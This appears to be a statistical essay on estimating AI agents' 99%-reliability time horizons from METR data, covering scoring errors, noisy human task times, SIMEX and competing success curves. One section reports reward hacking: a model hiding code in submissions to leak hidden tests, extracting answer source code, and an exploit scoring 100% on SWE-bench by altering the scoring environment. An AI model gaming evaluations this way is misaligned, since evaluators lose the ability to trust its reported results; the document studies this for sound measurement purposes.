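Checking failures takes little work at high success rates because there are few of them. An AI that scores 98% on 300 tasks has six recorded failures, so people can study each one closely. Doing so can bring e close to zero.

Wrong passes are harder to find because they are mixed in with the 294 successes. An evaluator who checks only the failures will correct scores upwards and never downwards, so the resulting T99 is more likely to be too long. The platinum benchmarks have this weakness. Nobody read a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their count of faults as a lower bound. Evaluators can address this by also reading a random sample of the successes, but to rule out a 1% rate of wrong passes they must read 299 successes without finding one.

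Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Suppose 10% of tasks have a fault and each reviewer misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, three reviewers would leave faults in 0.27% of the tasks. But if one fault in five cannot be found by reading the task, at least 2% of the tasks will still have faults however many people read them. Some faults appear only when the software runs, and Wang and colleagues' auditor found more of them when it could also read records of earlier runs. The experience with SWE-bench Verified also suggests that adding reviewers has limits, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes that a single round of human review is not enough.

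Automatic checks can catch some of what readers miss. Zhang and colleagues tested a benchmark's scoring program on attempts whose quality they already knew before they trusted it. The program had to accept the reference solution, reject some of the deliberately spoiled attempts, and return the same verdicts in three repeated runs. They also deleted individual checks from the program to see whether any spoiled attempt would then be accepted.

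Reviewers introduce errors of their own. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with those another team of experts made to 100 of the same maths questions. The two sets agreed on 99, and on the other question an expert from the other team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One error is too few to estimate the usual rate, but one in 100 is already as many failures as T99 allows.

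Ambiguous instructions are a separate problem, because two careful reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a solution is right. The evaluator then has to rewrite the task or drop it. Dropping all such tasks makes the scores more trustworthy, but the suite then measures success only on clearly specified work, and many of people's requests to AIs are less clear.

### Runs in which the AI cheats

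Some scoring errors come from the AI's own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task, so f in the notation above was 100%. The exploit worked because the official scoring program ran its tests in an environment that the AI could modify.

When an evaluator does detect cheating, the result depends on how the evaluator counts it. METR (2026) faced this choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled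 out the expected answer. METR calculated T50 in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | T50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all data for several long tasks that the estimate depends on. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing AIs, which makes the 270-hour estimate implausible.

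The same choice would matter for T99 even if cheating were rare. Suppose an AI solves 97 short tasks honestly and cheats on three others after getting stuck. It scores 97% if cheating counts as failure, and 100% if the evaluator accepts the cheating runs or leaves them out. Leaving them out overstates the ability of any AI that cheats mainly when it cannot find an honest solution. Counting them as failures understates the AI's ability if it could have solved the three tasks honestly. Counting them as failures may still be the right rule for someone deciding whether to delegate work, since a person who receives a faked result has to redo the job.

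### How errors in human times flatten the curve

Even with perfect scoring, the evaluator needs to know how long each task takes people. Alexander Barry estimated the error in these times in a METR research note of March 2026. He compared the times of different people who had succeeded at the same task, treating each time as the true length multiplied by a random factor. He found that about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. Among tasks with both expert estimates and timed attempts, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

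When several people complete a task, averaging their times gives a better estimate of its length. Under Barry's model, 80% of averages of four timed attempts are within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. But by Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no usable timings for them.

Errors in human time misplace tasks horizontally on the success curve and make the curve look flatter than it is. Suppose an AI has a true T99 of one minute and a slope of 1. Two tasks are listed at one minute of human time, but one really takes 15 seconds and the other four minutes. The AI succeeds on 99.7% of runs of the shorter task and 96.1% of runs of the longer one, for an average of 97.9%. Its failure rate on one-minute tasks therefore appears to be 2.1% instead of 1%. The two errors don't cancel because the success rate can rise at most one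 percentage point above 99% but can fall much further below it.

Errors in task length cancel in the middle of the curve. If the stated time of the two tasks equals the AI's T50, it succeeds in 80% of runs on the shorter task and 20% on the longer one, which averages to 50%. If every task's stated time were either four times too long or four times too short, with equal probability, the measured T50 would be correct, but T80 would be 42% too short and T99 53% too short.

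T50 is inaccurate for a different reason when it is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The stated times of these tasks are disproportionately likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the ranking. An AI that solves them therefore appears to handle longer tasks than it does. As a rough check, Barry reduced all stated times above eight hours to eight hours, and the T50 of recent AIs fell by 10% to 15%.

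### SIMEX

Barry also tried a standard statistical method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove unknown errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more errors, see how the horizons respond, and project the trend back to zero error. His procedure has four steps:

1. Set the size of the existing errors. On the scale of natural logarithms, Barry used a variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful timed attempts and 1.05² for an expert estimate.
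2. Multiply each stated time by a random factor whose log variance is λ times the existing one. Barry made 200 such data sets for each value of λ. The total variance is then 1 + λ times the original.
3. Fit the success curve to each data set and calculate the horizons. Then fit the trend T(λ) = T(0) × exp(bλ), where T(0) is the horizon from the original data.
4. Set λ to −1, where the total variance would be zero. The corrected horizon is T(0) × exp(−b).

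The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's T50 by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its T80 by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, T50 fell by 26% and T80 rose by 19%. These directions fit the reasoning above, since Opus 4.6 was near the end of the suite and noise makes T80 too short. T80 rose consistently across AIs, while T50 barely changed for those released before Claude Opus 4.5.

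T80 changes by only 9%, but T99 changes much more because it depends on the ratio of T50 to T80. Under the log-logistic formula, the two pairs of T50 and T80 values give Opus 4.6 a T99 of about 19 seconds before the change and about 71 seconds after it. Neither figure is a good estimate of T99, but the comparison shows that errors in human times alone could change the estimate nearly fourfold.

The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, T50 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled, depending on the random draw. He could not rule out a true reduction in T50 of 0% to 60% for the best AIs, or an increase in T80 of 0% to 50%. He plans to examine the problem further with simulations and with Bayesian models that include the timing errors directly.

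SIMEX also depends on how the errors arise. Barry's version assumes *classical* error, in which the stated time is the true time multiplied by a random factor unrelated to the true time. A contractor who works unusually slowly one day causes this kind of error. With *Berkson* error, the true time is instead the stated time multiplied by a random factor unrelated to the stated time. It arises when someone assigns one round figure to a group of tasks whose true lengths scatter around it. METR's rating of eight hours for every RE-Bench problem may be an example.

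Under Berkson error, the longest stated times are not too high on average, so less correction is needed. But SIMEX always adds classical noise, and the refitted results shift in the same direction whichever kind of error the data originally contained. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that SIMEX therefore overcorrects when the error is Berkson. In Zhao's example, the excess is 5.5% with errors as large as Barry's for single timings, and 9.9% with errors as large as Barry's for expert estimates. The objection also applies to T80, but these percentages don't, because the example concerns a parameter estimated from repeated runs.

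METR cannot tell from the SIMEX trend which kind of error is present. Tasks that have both an expert estimate and timed attempts could provide some evidence. If the estimates have Berkson error, tasks with twice the estimate should take about twice as long on average. If the error is classical, they should take less than twice as long.

### Why very short tasks are hard to time

Fixed overheads matter much more at GPT-5's computed T99 of 29 seconds than on long tasks. If reading the instructions takes 20 seconds, counting that time turns a 30-second task into a 50-second one, a rise of 67%, but adds only 0.3% to a two-hour task. Familiarity also makes a large difference, since someone who knows a command types it in five seconds, while someone who has to look it up may need a minute. Kwa estimates that different timing conventions could change METR's horizons by more than a factor of 1.25,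 and the effect is probably larger for tasks that take seconds.

METR's shortest tasks, the SWAA items, were not meant for measuring horizons at success rates near 100%. Barry treated their human times as exact, because METR had timed them differently and they have almost no influence on the horizons he was studying. Kwa considers SWAA to be of lower quality than some easy benchmarks such as GSM8K. He thinks this does not harm METR's trend, which looks much the same whether GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of half a second or three seconds. For T99, however, these tasks would be among the most important in the suite. Vendrow and colleagues removed almost 9% of their GSM8K sample, so SWAA seems unlikely to have an error rate below 1% without similar cleaning.

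Tasks of a few minutes are easier to time, but human time is a poor guide to how difficult they are for AIs. According to Fithian, that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. When difficulty changes this little, small scoring errors have a large effect on the horizon. For example, if an AI's true success rate falls from 99.3% on two-minute tasks to 98.8% on 30-minute tasks, in a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, its true T99 is about ten minutes. If the scoring wrongly fails three in every thousand successful runs, the observed T99 drops to two minutes.

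## Why curves that agree at 50% and 80% disagree at 99%

Even if all scoring were correct and the human times were exact, METR's suite would have too few short tasks to measure failure rates directly near 99% success. Estimating T99 therefore requires extending a curve from tasks that the AI fails much more often, and several standard curves fit those tasks about equally well. For Claude Opus 4.6, curves with the same T50 and T80 give T99 values ranging from practically zero to over a minute.

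### A constant chance of failure per minute

The simplest success curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It describes failure by the *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI's hazard is roughly constant for every minute of human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

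p(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard. Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, reasons from how long tasks are built. A long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the whole attempt. If every minute's worth of steps has the same chance of failure, independent of the rest, the success rates multiply. An AI that succeeds at 80% of 20-minute tasks will succeed at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of one-hour tasks. It makes no difference whether one thinks of the hour as three steps of 20 minutes or sixty of one minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and T50 is the AI's half-life, as with a radioactive atom.

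Solving for the horizon gives T_q = −ln q/λ. The hazard cancels from the ratio of two horizons:

T99/T50 = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.0145

T99 is about 1/69 of T50, which Ord rounds to 1/70. By the same formula, T80 is about a third of T50 and T90 about a seventh. Beyond 99%, each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord drew exponential curves over the success rates that Kwa and colleagues had published for six AIs. The exponential curves fitted some AIs better than the log-logistic curves and others worse, and he judged the two about equal overall, without a formal comparison. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two. He also checked it against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. The ratio of T80 to T50 is 0.25, while the exponential's constant hazard predicts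 0.32, a difference he considered within the margin of error.

Human results fit a constant hazard less well. In the same data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also points out that averaging over people of different skill would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

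More recent AIs are further from the exponential curve. On that curve, T50 is 3.1 times T80, whereas the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about ten.

### Letting the hazard change

The Weibull curve adds a second parameter, k, which lets the hazard rise or fall with length:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and if k is above 1, it rises. The ratio of horizons is the exponential one raised to the power 1/k:

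T99/T50 = (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) = (1/69)^(1/k)

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Zhao gives Hamilton's values of k as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AIs and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord gave up his assumption of a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every AI. The Weibull curve's better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the special case it contains. The result describes success across tasks of different lengths and leaves open whether the hazard falls during any single task.

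A small k makes T99 very short. If an AI has a T50 of 12 hours, its T99 is 10 minutes when k is 1, 6.5 minutes when k is 0.9, and 37 seconds when k is 0.6. The spread of k among leading AIs therefore changes T99 about tenfold. With the human k of 0.37 and a T50 of an hour and a half, the formula gives people a T99 of 0.06 seconds, which is shorter than any task. The Weibull curve may fit the human data well around the middle, but it is not credible at 99%.

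Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80, so Ord expected its k to be low, like the human k. Instead, the fit gave it a k similar to that of other AIs and a scale similar to that of humans. This puzzled Ord, who suspects the result is noise because there is little data on any one AI.

For METR's log-logistic curve, the equivalent ratio is

T99/T50 = (1/99)^(1/β)

According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only 1/20 as long. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. His main conclusion is that nobody knows which curve is right, so 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

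The plausibility argument is weak, because someone who thinks of failure as a hazard per minute can expect a log-logistic curve just as reasonably as a Weibull curve. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, as in Ord's original picture, but that the hazard is higher for some tasks than for others. The average success curve then depends on how the hazards are distributed, and Zhao shows that every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise in this way.

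### Five curves for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry's analysis for METR gives Opus 4.6 a T50 of 719 minutes and a T80 of about 70. Two more curves are useful for comparison. The *probit* curve replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution, and the *Cauchy* curve uses a distribution with much thicker tails:

probit: p(t) = Φ(b(ln h − ln t))

Cauchy: p(t) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(c(ln h − ln t))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, h is again T50, and b and c are slopes.

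The log-logistic, Weibull, probit and Cauchy curves each have two parameters, so T50 and T80 determine them completely. The ratio T50/T80 is 10.27. For the log-logistic curve, this gives a slope β of 0.595 and the same T99 of 19 seconds as before. For the Weibull curve, it gives

k = ln(ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) / ln 10.27 = 0.487

T99 = 719 × (1/69)^(1/0.487) = 0.12 minutes, or 7 seconds

In fact, all four curves obey the same rule,

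T99 = T50 × (T80/T50)^m

and differ only in the exponent m. An exponential curve has one parameter, so it can match T50 but then misses T80, which it puts at 231 minutes. The table gives m, the failure rates that each curve predicts at three task lengths, and T99.

| Curve | m | Failures at 4 hours | Failures at 10 minutes | Failures at 1 minute | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 2.76 | 35% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 69 seconds |
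| Log-logistic | 3.31 | 34% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 3.74 | 33% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 7 seconds |
| Cauchy | 23.1 | 32% | 12% | 8.0% | practically zero |
| Exponential, T50 only | – | 21% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10 minutes |

Under the Cauchy curve, Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, so the model would fail more than 1% of the time at any task a person could do.

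At four hours, between T80 and T50, the four two-parameter curves agree to within about three percentage points, so no realistic number of four-hour tasks would distinguish them. Short tasks distinguish them better, but telling a 2.0% failure rate from a 2.8% one at one minute, with a 5% error rate and 80% power, takes about 2,000 independent one-minute tasks. The Cauchy curve would be much easier to rule out because it predicts an 8% failure rate on those tasks.

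The curves disagree because they make different assumptions about how quickly failures become rarer as tasks get shorter. Under the exponential curve, the failure rate on short tasks is proportional to their length, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires tasks a tenth as long. Under the log-logistic and Weibull curves, it is proportional to length raised to the power β or k. With the values above, going from 99% to 99.9% shortens the horizon about 49-fold for the log-logistic and 115-fold for the Weibull. Under the probit curve, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power of length, and the same step shortens the horizon only eightfold. Under the Cauchy curve, the failure rate falls only with the logarithm of length, so shortening the task barely reduces it.

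### Why the gap here is smaller than Ord's factor of 20

For Opus 4.6, the Weibull's T99 is shorter than the log-logistic's by a factor of 2.7, far less than the 20 that Ord gives. The main reason is that the curves in the table are forced to agree at two points. When a Weibull and a log-logistic curve share T50 and T80, the gap between them at 99% is

(T50/T80)^(3.74 − 3.31) = (T50/T80)^0.42

using unrounded exponents. To reach 20, T50 would have to be over 1,200 times T80, which is far outside anything METR has reported.

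Ord's figure comes from curves fitted separately to all the data. Each curve therefore has its own T50 and slope, and the two needn't agree at 80%. A moderate disagreement there can become a large one at 99%. For example, if a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with β = 1.13 have the same T50, their T80 values differ by a factor of 1.9 and their T99 values by a factor of 20.

Separate fits don't always diverge so much. Barry also fitted a Weibull curve to all of Opus 4.6's results for METR. Working back from the noise-adjusted values he lists gives a T50 of about 11 hours 10 minutes and a T80 of about 68 minutes, both close to the log-logistic values. The T99 would be about eight seconds, about 2.5 times shorter than the log-logistic's. The gap between the two curves therefore depends on the AI and the data, so the factor of 20 is not a general conversion rate. But even the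 smaller gap is larger than METR could resolve, and these are only two of the possible curves.

### How a small error in the slope grows

Suppose someone knew for certain that the log-logistic shape was right. T99 would still be hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on the slope. Taking logarithms of the horizon formula gives

ln T_q = ln h − logit(q)/β

where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. At 50%, logit(q) is 0, and the slope has no effect. It is 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, so an error in 1/β affects the logarithm of T99 3.3 times as much as that of T80.

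For Opus 4.6, 1/β is 1.68. If its standard error is 10% and h is known exactly, the standard error of ln T99 is 4.60 × 0.168 = 0.77. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or a factor of e^1.51 = 4.5. With a central estimate of 19 seconds, the range for T99 is 4 to 87 seconds. The same error in 1/β gives a factor of 1.6 each way at 80%, 2.1 at 90%, and 9.7 at 99.9%.

A 10% error in 1/β is modest. Zhao fitted log-logistic curves to METR's two public data releases, the first using the original task suite and the second using the enlarged one. For four AIs that are among the leading ones in both releases, the estimate of 1/β rose by 2%, 18%, 24% and 40% from the first to the second. The 40% rise was for GPT-5, whose T50 doubled from 121 to 241 minutes while the T99 computed from Zhao's fits fell from 1 minute 56 seconds to 44 seconds. METR's own published horizons for GPT-5 on the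 original suite imply a T99 of 29 seconds, a quarter of Zhao's figure for largely the same runs.

Mistakes in T50 also affect T99. Rewriting the log-logistic rule puts a number on Kwa's point that success on very long tasks flattens the whole curve:

T99 = T80^3.31 / T50^2.31

Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6's T50 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If T80 were held at 70 minutes, T99 would be about two minutes at the lower end of that interval and 0.4 seconds at the upper end. In a real refit, T80 would change too.

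In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code, which had included a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the T50 of recent AIs by up to 20% and generally raised T80. Even if T80 had stayed the same, a 20% cut in T50 would lengthen T99 by 68%.

### Whether T99 follows the trends in T50 and T80

METR expects T99 to grow at about the same pace as T50 and T80, and this expectation doesn't depend on the log-logistic curve. If the success curve keeps its shape as AIs improve and only shifts along the logarithmic time axis, every horizon grows by the same factor, whatever that shape is. In Ord's constant-hazard model, for instance, halving the hazard doubles T50, T80 and T99. His revised view also allows for equal growth, since he sees little change in k over the years and a steady fall in the overall hazard.

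The weak point is the constant shape. Under the log-logistic curve, if g50, g80 and g99 are the numbers of doublings per year,

g99 = g50 + 3.31 × (g80 − g50)

Extrapolating to T99 more than triples any difference between the T50 and T80 trends. The original study's doubling times of 207 and 204 days imply a T99 doubling time of 197 days, which is reassuringly close to both. But if T80's true doubling time were 230 days, T99 would take 310 days to double. The original estimate can't rule this out, because Ord cites a margin of about 40 days on the T50 trend alone. If T80's doubling time were 43% longer than T50's, T99 would not grow at all.

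Other data give only loose support. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AIs' results to infer how long tasks take humans, then estimates horizons from those times. It reports a doubling time of about six months for T50, but for T80 it reports about six months in one place and seven in another. If both horizons double in six months, so does T99. If T80 takes seven months, the formula gives more than 11 months for T99, so a rounding difference in T80's doubling time nearly halves T99's growth rate.

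*BRIDGE* also finds that success falls much more steeply with difficulty on METR's tasks (a slope of 3.92) than on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work (1.10), so a ratio of T99 to T50 measured on one set of tasks can't simply be applied to another. For some benchmarks, nobody has measured a slope. Where only an overall score was available, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length. This fixes T99 at about 1/200 of T50 for every AI, so horizons calculated this way can't be used to tell whether the ratio changes.

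A direct test compares T50/T80 across AIs in a single data release, so they all face the same tasks. The table uses Zhao's fits to the Time Horizon 1.1 data for the ten AIs with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. The last two columns follow from his T50 and slope.

| AI | T50 (minutes) | T50/T80 | T99 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 | 4.9 | 31 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 100 | 4.3 | 48 |
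| o3 | 188 | 4.6 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 4.0 | 136 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 5.7 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 5.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 | 5.0 | 99 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 7.4 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 9.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 8.0 | 63 |

T50 increases tenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but T99 does not tend to increase. Gemini 3 Pro has the longest T99 and Opus 4.6 has the shortest, although Opus 4.6's T50 is three times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's. The ratio of T50 to T80 is highest for the three AIs with the longest T50. Taken literally, these fits contradict METR's expectation.

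But they are weak evidence against it. Zhao gives no intervals for the slopes, and the error calculation above shows that modest noise could hide a real increase in T99. The flat curves at the bottom of the table may also result from overstated human times for the suite's longest tasks. Barry's SIMEX correction lowers Opus 4.6's ratio from about ten to six, the top of the range in the original study.

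There is also some evidence for a constant slope. Fithian found that giving all AIs the same slope predicted unseen results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that much of the variation in the table is noise. But those measures mostly reflect tasks on which AIs fail fairly often, where a 10% difference in slope barely matters. A shared slope may therefore predict success on two-hour tasks best and still hide differences that change T99 several times over. It also can't confirm METR's expectation, because sharing a slope forces T99 to grow exactly as fast as T50.

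T99 might not grow steadily even if ability does. If difficulty rises as little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks as Fithian estimates, an AI that reaches 99% on 2-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to reach 99% on 30-minute tasks. T99 could therefore stay around a minute or two for some time and then quickly increase roughly fifteenfold. The T50 of leading AIs passed this range long ago, so its recent growth wouldn't show the jump.

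### How far T99 lags behind T50

If the shape stays constant, the ratio of T50 to T99 determines how many years T99 is behind T50. Under Ord's constant hazard, the ratio is 69, or about six doublings. Using the seven-month doubling time known in 2025, he concluded that T99 reaches a given length about four years after T50 does.

T50 has since grown faster. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). At four months, the constant-hazard lag shrinks to two years. The other curves, matched to Opus 4.6's T50 and T80, give longer lags:

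| Curve | T50/T99 | Doublings | Lag at 7 months per doubling | Lag at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Probit | 630 | 9.3 | 5.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Log-logistic | 2,300 | 11.1 | 6.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Weibull | 6,000 | 12.6 | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |

At the current pace, the log-logistic gives a lag of 3.7 years. This is close to Ord's original estimate because the flatter curve lengthens the lag about as much as the faster trend shortens it.

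In *Three Hazards Under One Horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the T50 trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. He regards three accounts (a constant hazard, a chance of error that changes from step to step, and a log-logistic curve) as descriptions of the same data at different levels. He recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish how success rates vary between tasks.

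An independent reanalysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler supports the claim about T50. It treated the human times as uncertain, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons were less stable.

The choice of success curve can shift the forecast date for a one-hour T99 by more than two years, even when T50 is the same at every date. Opus 4.6 had a T50 of 719 minutes in February 2026. If every horizon doubles every four months from then, T99 reaches one hour in December 2026 with an exponential curve, January 2028 with a probit curve, August 2028 with a log-logistic curve, and February 2029 with a Weibull curve.

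## Failures on very easy tasks and more flexible curves

Every curve in the comparison above approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter. But AIs sometimes fail tasks that take a person only minutes or seconds, and a few such failures can change the whole fit. Several remedies make T50 and T80 more stable, but none gives a trustworthy T99, because METR has too few short tasks to tell whether an AI's success rate ever reaches 99%.

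### Why a few failures flatten the curve

METR fits each curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the T50 and slope that make the observed results most probable. The fitting program maximises a sum over tasks:

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the success rate the curve predicts for a task, S is the AI's observed success rate on that task, and w is the weight that limits the influence of large task families.

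The term ln(1 − p) falls without limit as p approaches 1, so a failure lowers the sum most where the curve predicts near-certain success. Without the weights, one failed run lowers the sum by 0.7 if the predicted success rate is 50%, by 2.3 if it is 90%, and by 6.9 if it is 99.9%.

Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% for a group of easy tasks, but the AI succeeds in only 90% of its runs on them. This error lowers the sum by 0.37 per run compared with a correct prediction. Predicting 50% where the AI achieves 60% is also an error of about ten percentage points, but it lowers the sum by only 0.02 per run. The best fit therefore avoids the large loss at the top, even if it is less accurate in the middle. Since only the position and slope of a log-logistic curve can be adjusted, the best fit is a flatter curve.

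A flatter curve drops to 80% at a shorter task length, which lowers T80. For the best AIs, it also raises T50. The curve pivots around the lengths where the data constrain it, and beyond them a flatter curve is higher, so it reaches 50% at a longer length. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so no failures on such tasks can lower the curve at long lengths.

Barry measured the effect in his March 2026 note for METR by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitting the curve. Although this only added successes, T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, while T80 nearly doubled to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in T50, probably because its T50 was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

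If we take the new T80 as two hours, the log-logistic formula gives a T99 of 3.7 minutes, about twelve times the earlier 19 seconds. The new curve still doesn't fit the data at high success rates. It predicts a 3.5% failure rate on 15-minute tasks, but the altered record has no failures on tasks shorter than that.

Barry also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, changed the horizons by less than 10%. So the failures that matter most are probably on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes. Some of these may come from broken tasks, but failures caused by broken tasks flatten the curve just as much as real mistakes by the AI.

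The same rigidity also lets failures on long tasks distort the fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% (±15 percentage points) of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR estimated its T50 at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this mismatch to the model's failure on every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve below the observed success rates on shorter tasks.

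### The penalty on steep slopes

The penalty on steep slopes that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had added to the flattening. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, METR's code maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation*, and use it to keep scarce data from producing extreme estimates. This one pulled every slope towards zero, where human time would have no bearing on success. Barry considers that pull poorly motivated, since nobody expects a slope of zero. METR kept the penalty in the code for convenience but raised C to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

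The penalty had raised T50 for the strongest AIs but tended to lower it for the weakest, because their T50 is shorter than most tasks in the suite and so lies on the other side of the pivot. The 12-hour figure in Barry's test already excludes the penalty, so removing the penalty did not solve the problem of failures on easy tasks.

### Making easy failures less costly

Barry compared eleven alternatives to METR's standard fit. One multiplies the log-logistic curve by 0.995:

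p(t) = 0.995 × σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The factor is a *reliability ceiling*, which sets every AI's failure rate to at least 1 in 200 on any task, however easy. A single failure can then lower the log-likelihood by at most ln 200, or 5.3, so it has less effect on the slope. Barry took the figure from research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, and writes that he didn't consider the exact choice carefully.

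A variant of this fit also accounts for runs of the same task tending to succeed or fail together. If an AI has a 0.5% chance of failing each run and the runs are independent, the chance of failing all six is about 1 in 64 trillion, but a single broken task can easily cause six failures. The variant draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution around the curve, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs. This raises the probability of six failures to about 1 in 360,000, so one broken task has much less influence on the fit.

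Another option is to replace likelihood with *least squares*, which minimises the weighted sum of (S − p)². An error of ten percentage points then adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error per run, wherever it occurs. This keeps stray failures on easy tasks from tilting the curve, but it also makes the fit insensitive to small differences in success rate near 100%, which T99 depends on. Predicting 99.9% where the true rate is 99% adds only 0.00008.

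Barry also tried giving all AIs the same slope. He began by replacing the pull towards zero with a pull towards the average slope. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as he strengthened this pull, which in the limit gives every AI a single *shared slope*. This assumes that the odds of success fall equally fast with task length for every AI. Because results from many AIs determine the slope, one AI's failures on easy tasks mostly shift its curve sideways instead of flattening it.

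The table shows how two of these changes affect Opus 4.6's horizons. The second and third rows are calculated backward from the noise-adjusted horizons Barry lists, and all the T99 values follow from the fitted curves. The last column uses the horizons after his SIMEX correction for errors in human times.

| Fit | T50 | T80 | T99 | T99 after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds | 71 seconds |
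| Own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 13 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Shared slope | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The ceiling lengthens T80 but shortens T99, because unavoidable slips account for half of the 1% of failures allowed at T99. The shared-slope fit gives a T99 about eleven times longer than the ceiling fit does. After SIMEX, the three values are within a factor of two of each other, but this is weak support for any of them because all three fits use a logistic shape between 80% and 99%, where the data provide little evidence for or against it.

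### Curves without a fixed shape

A more flexible curve could bend near the top without changing its slope in the middle. In his January note for METR, Kwa recommends a *monotone spline* to anyone who wants horizons at high success rates and has a large enough benchmark. A spline joins short polynomial pieces into one smooth curve, and the monotone version can never rise as tasks get longer. Kwa says METR does not use one because it has too few tasks and because a more elaborate curve would take longer to fit. Reproducing the horizons and their intervals already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

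Barry fitted each AI's results with a monotone spline with 15 knots, the points where the pieces of the curve meet. He also tried *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that success never rises with task length. Where observed success does rise, the method averages neighbouring results until it no longer does. He also used *local regression*, which fits a straight line around each task length, giving nearby tasks more weight, and allows success to rise with length.

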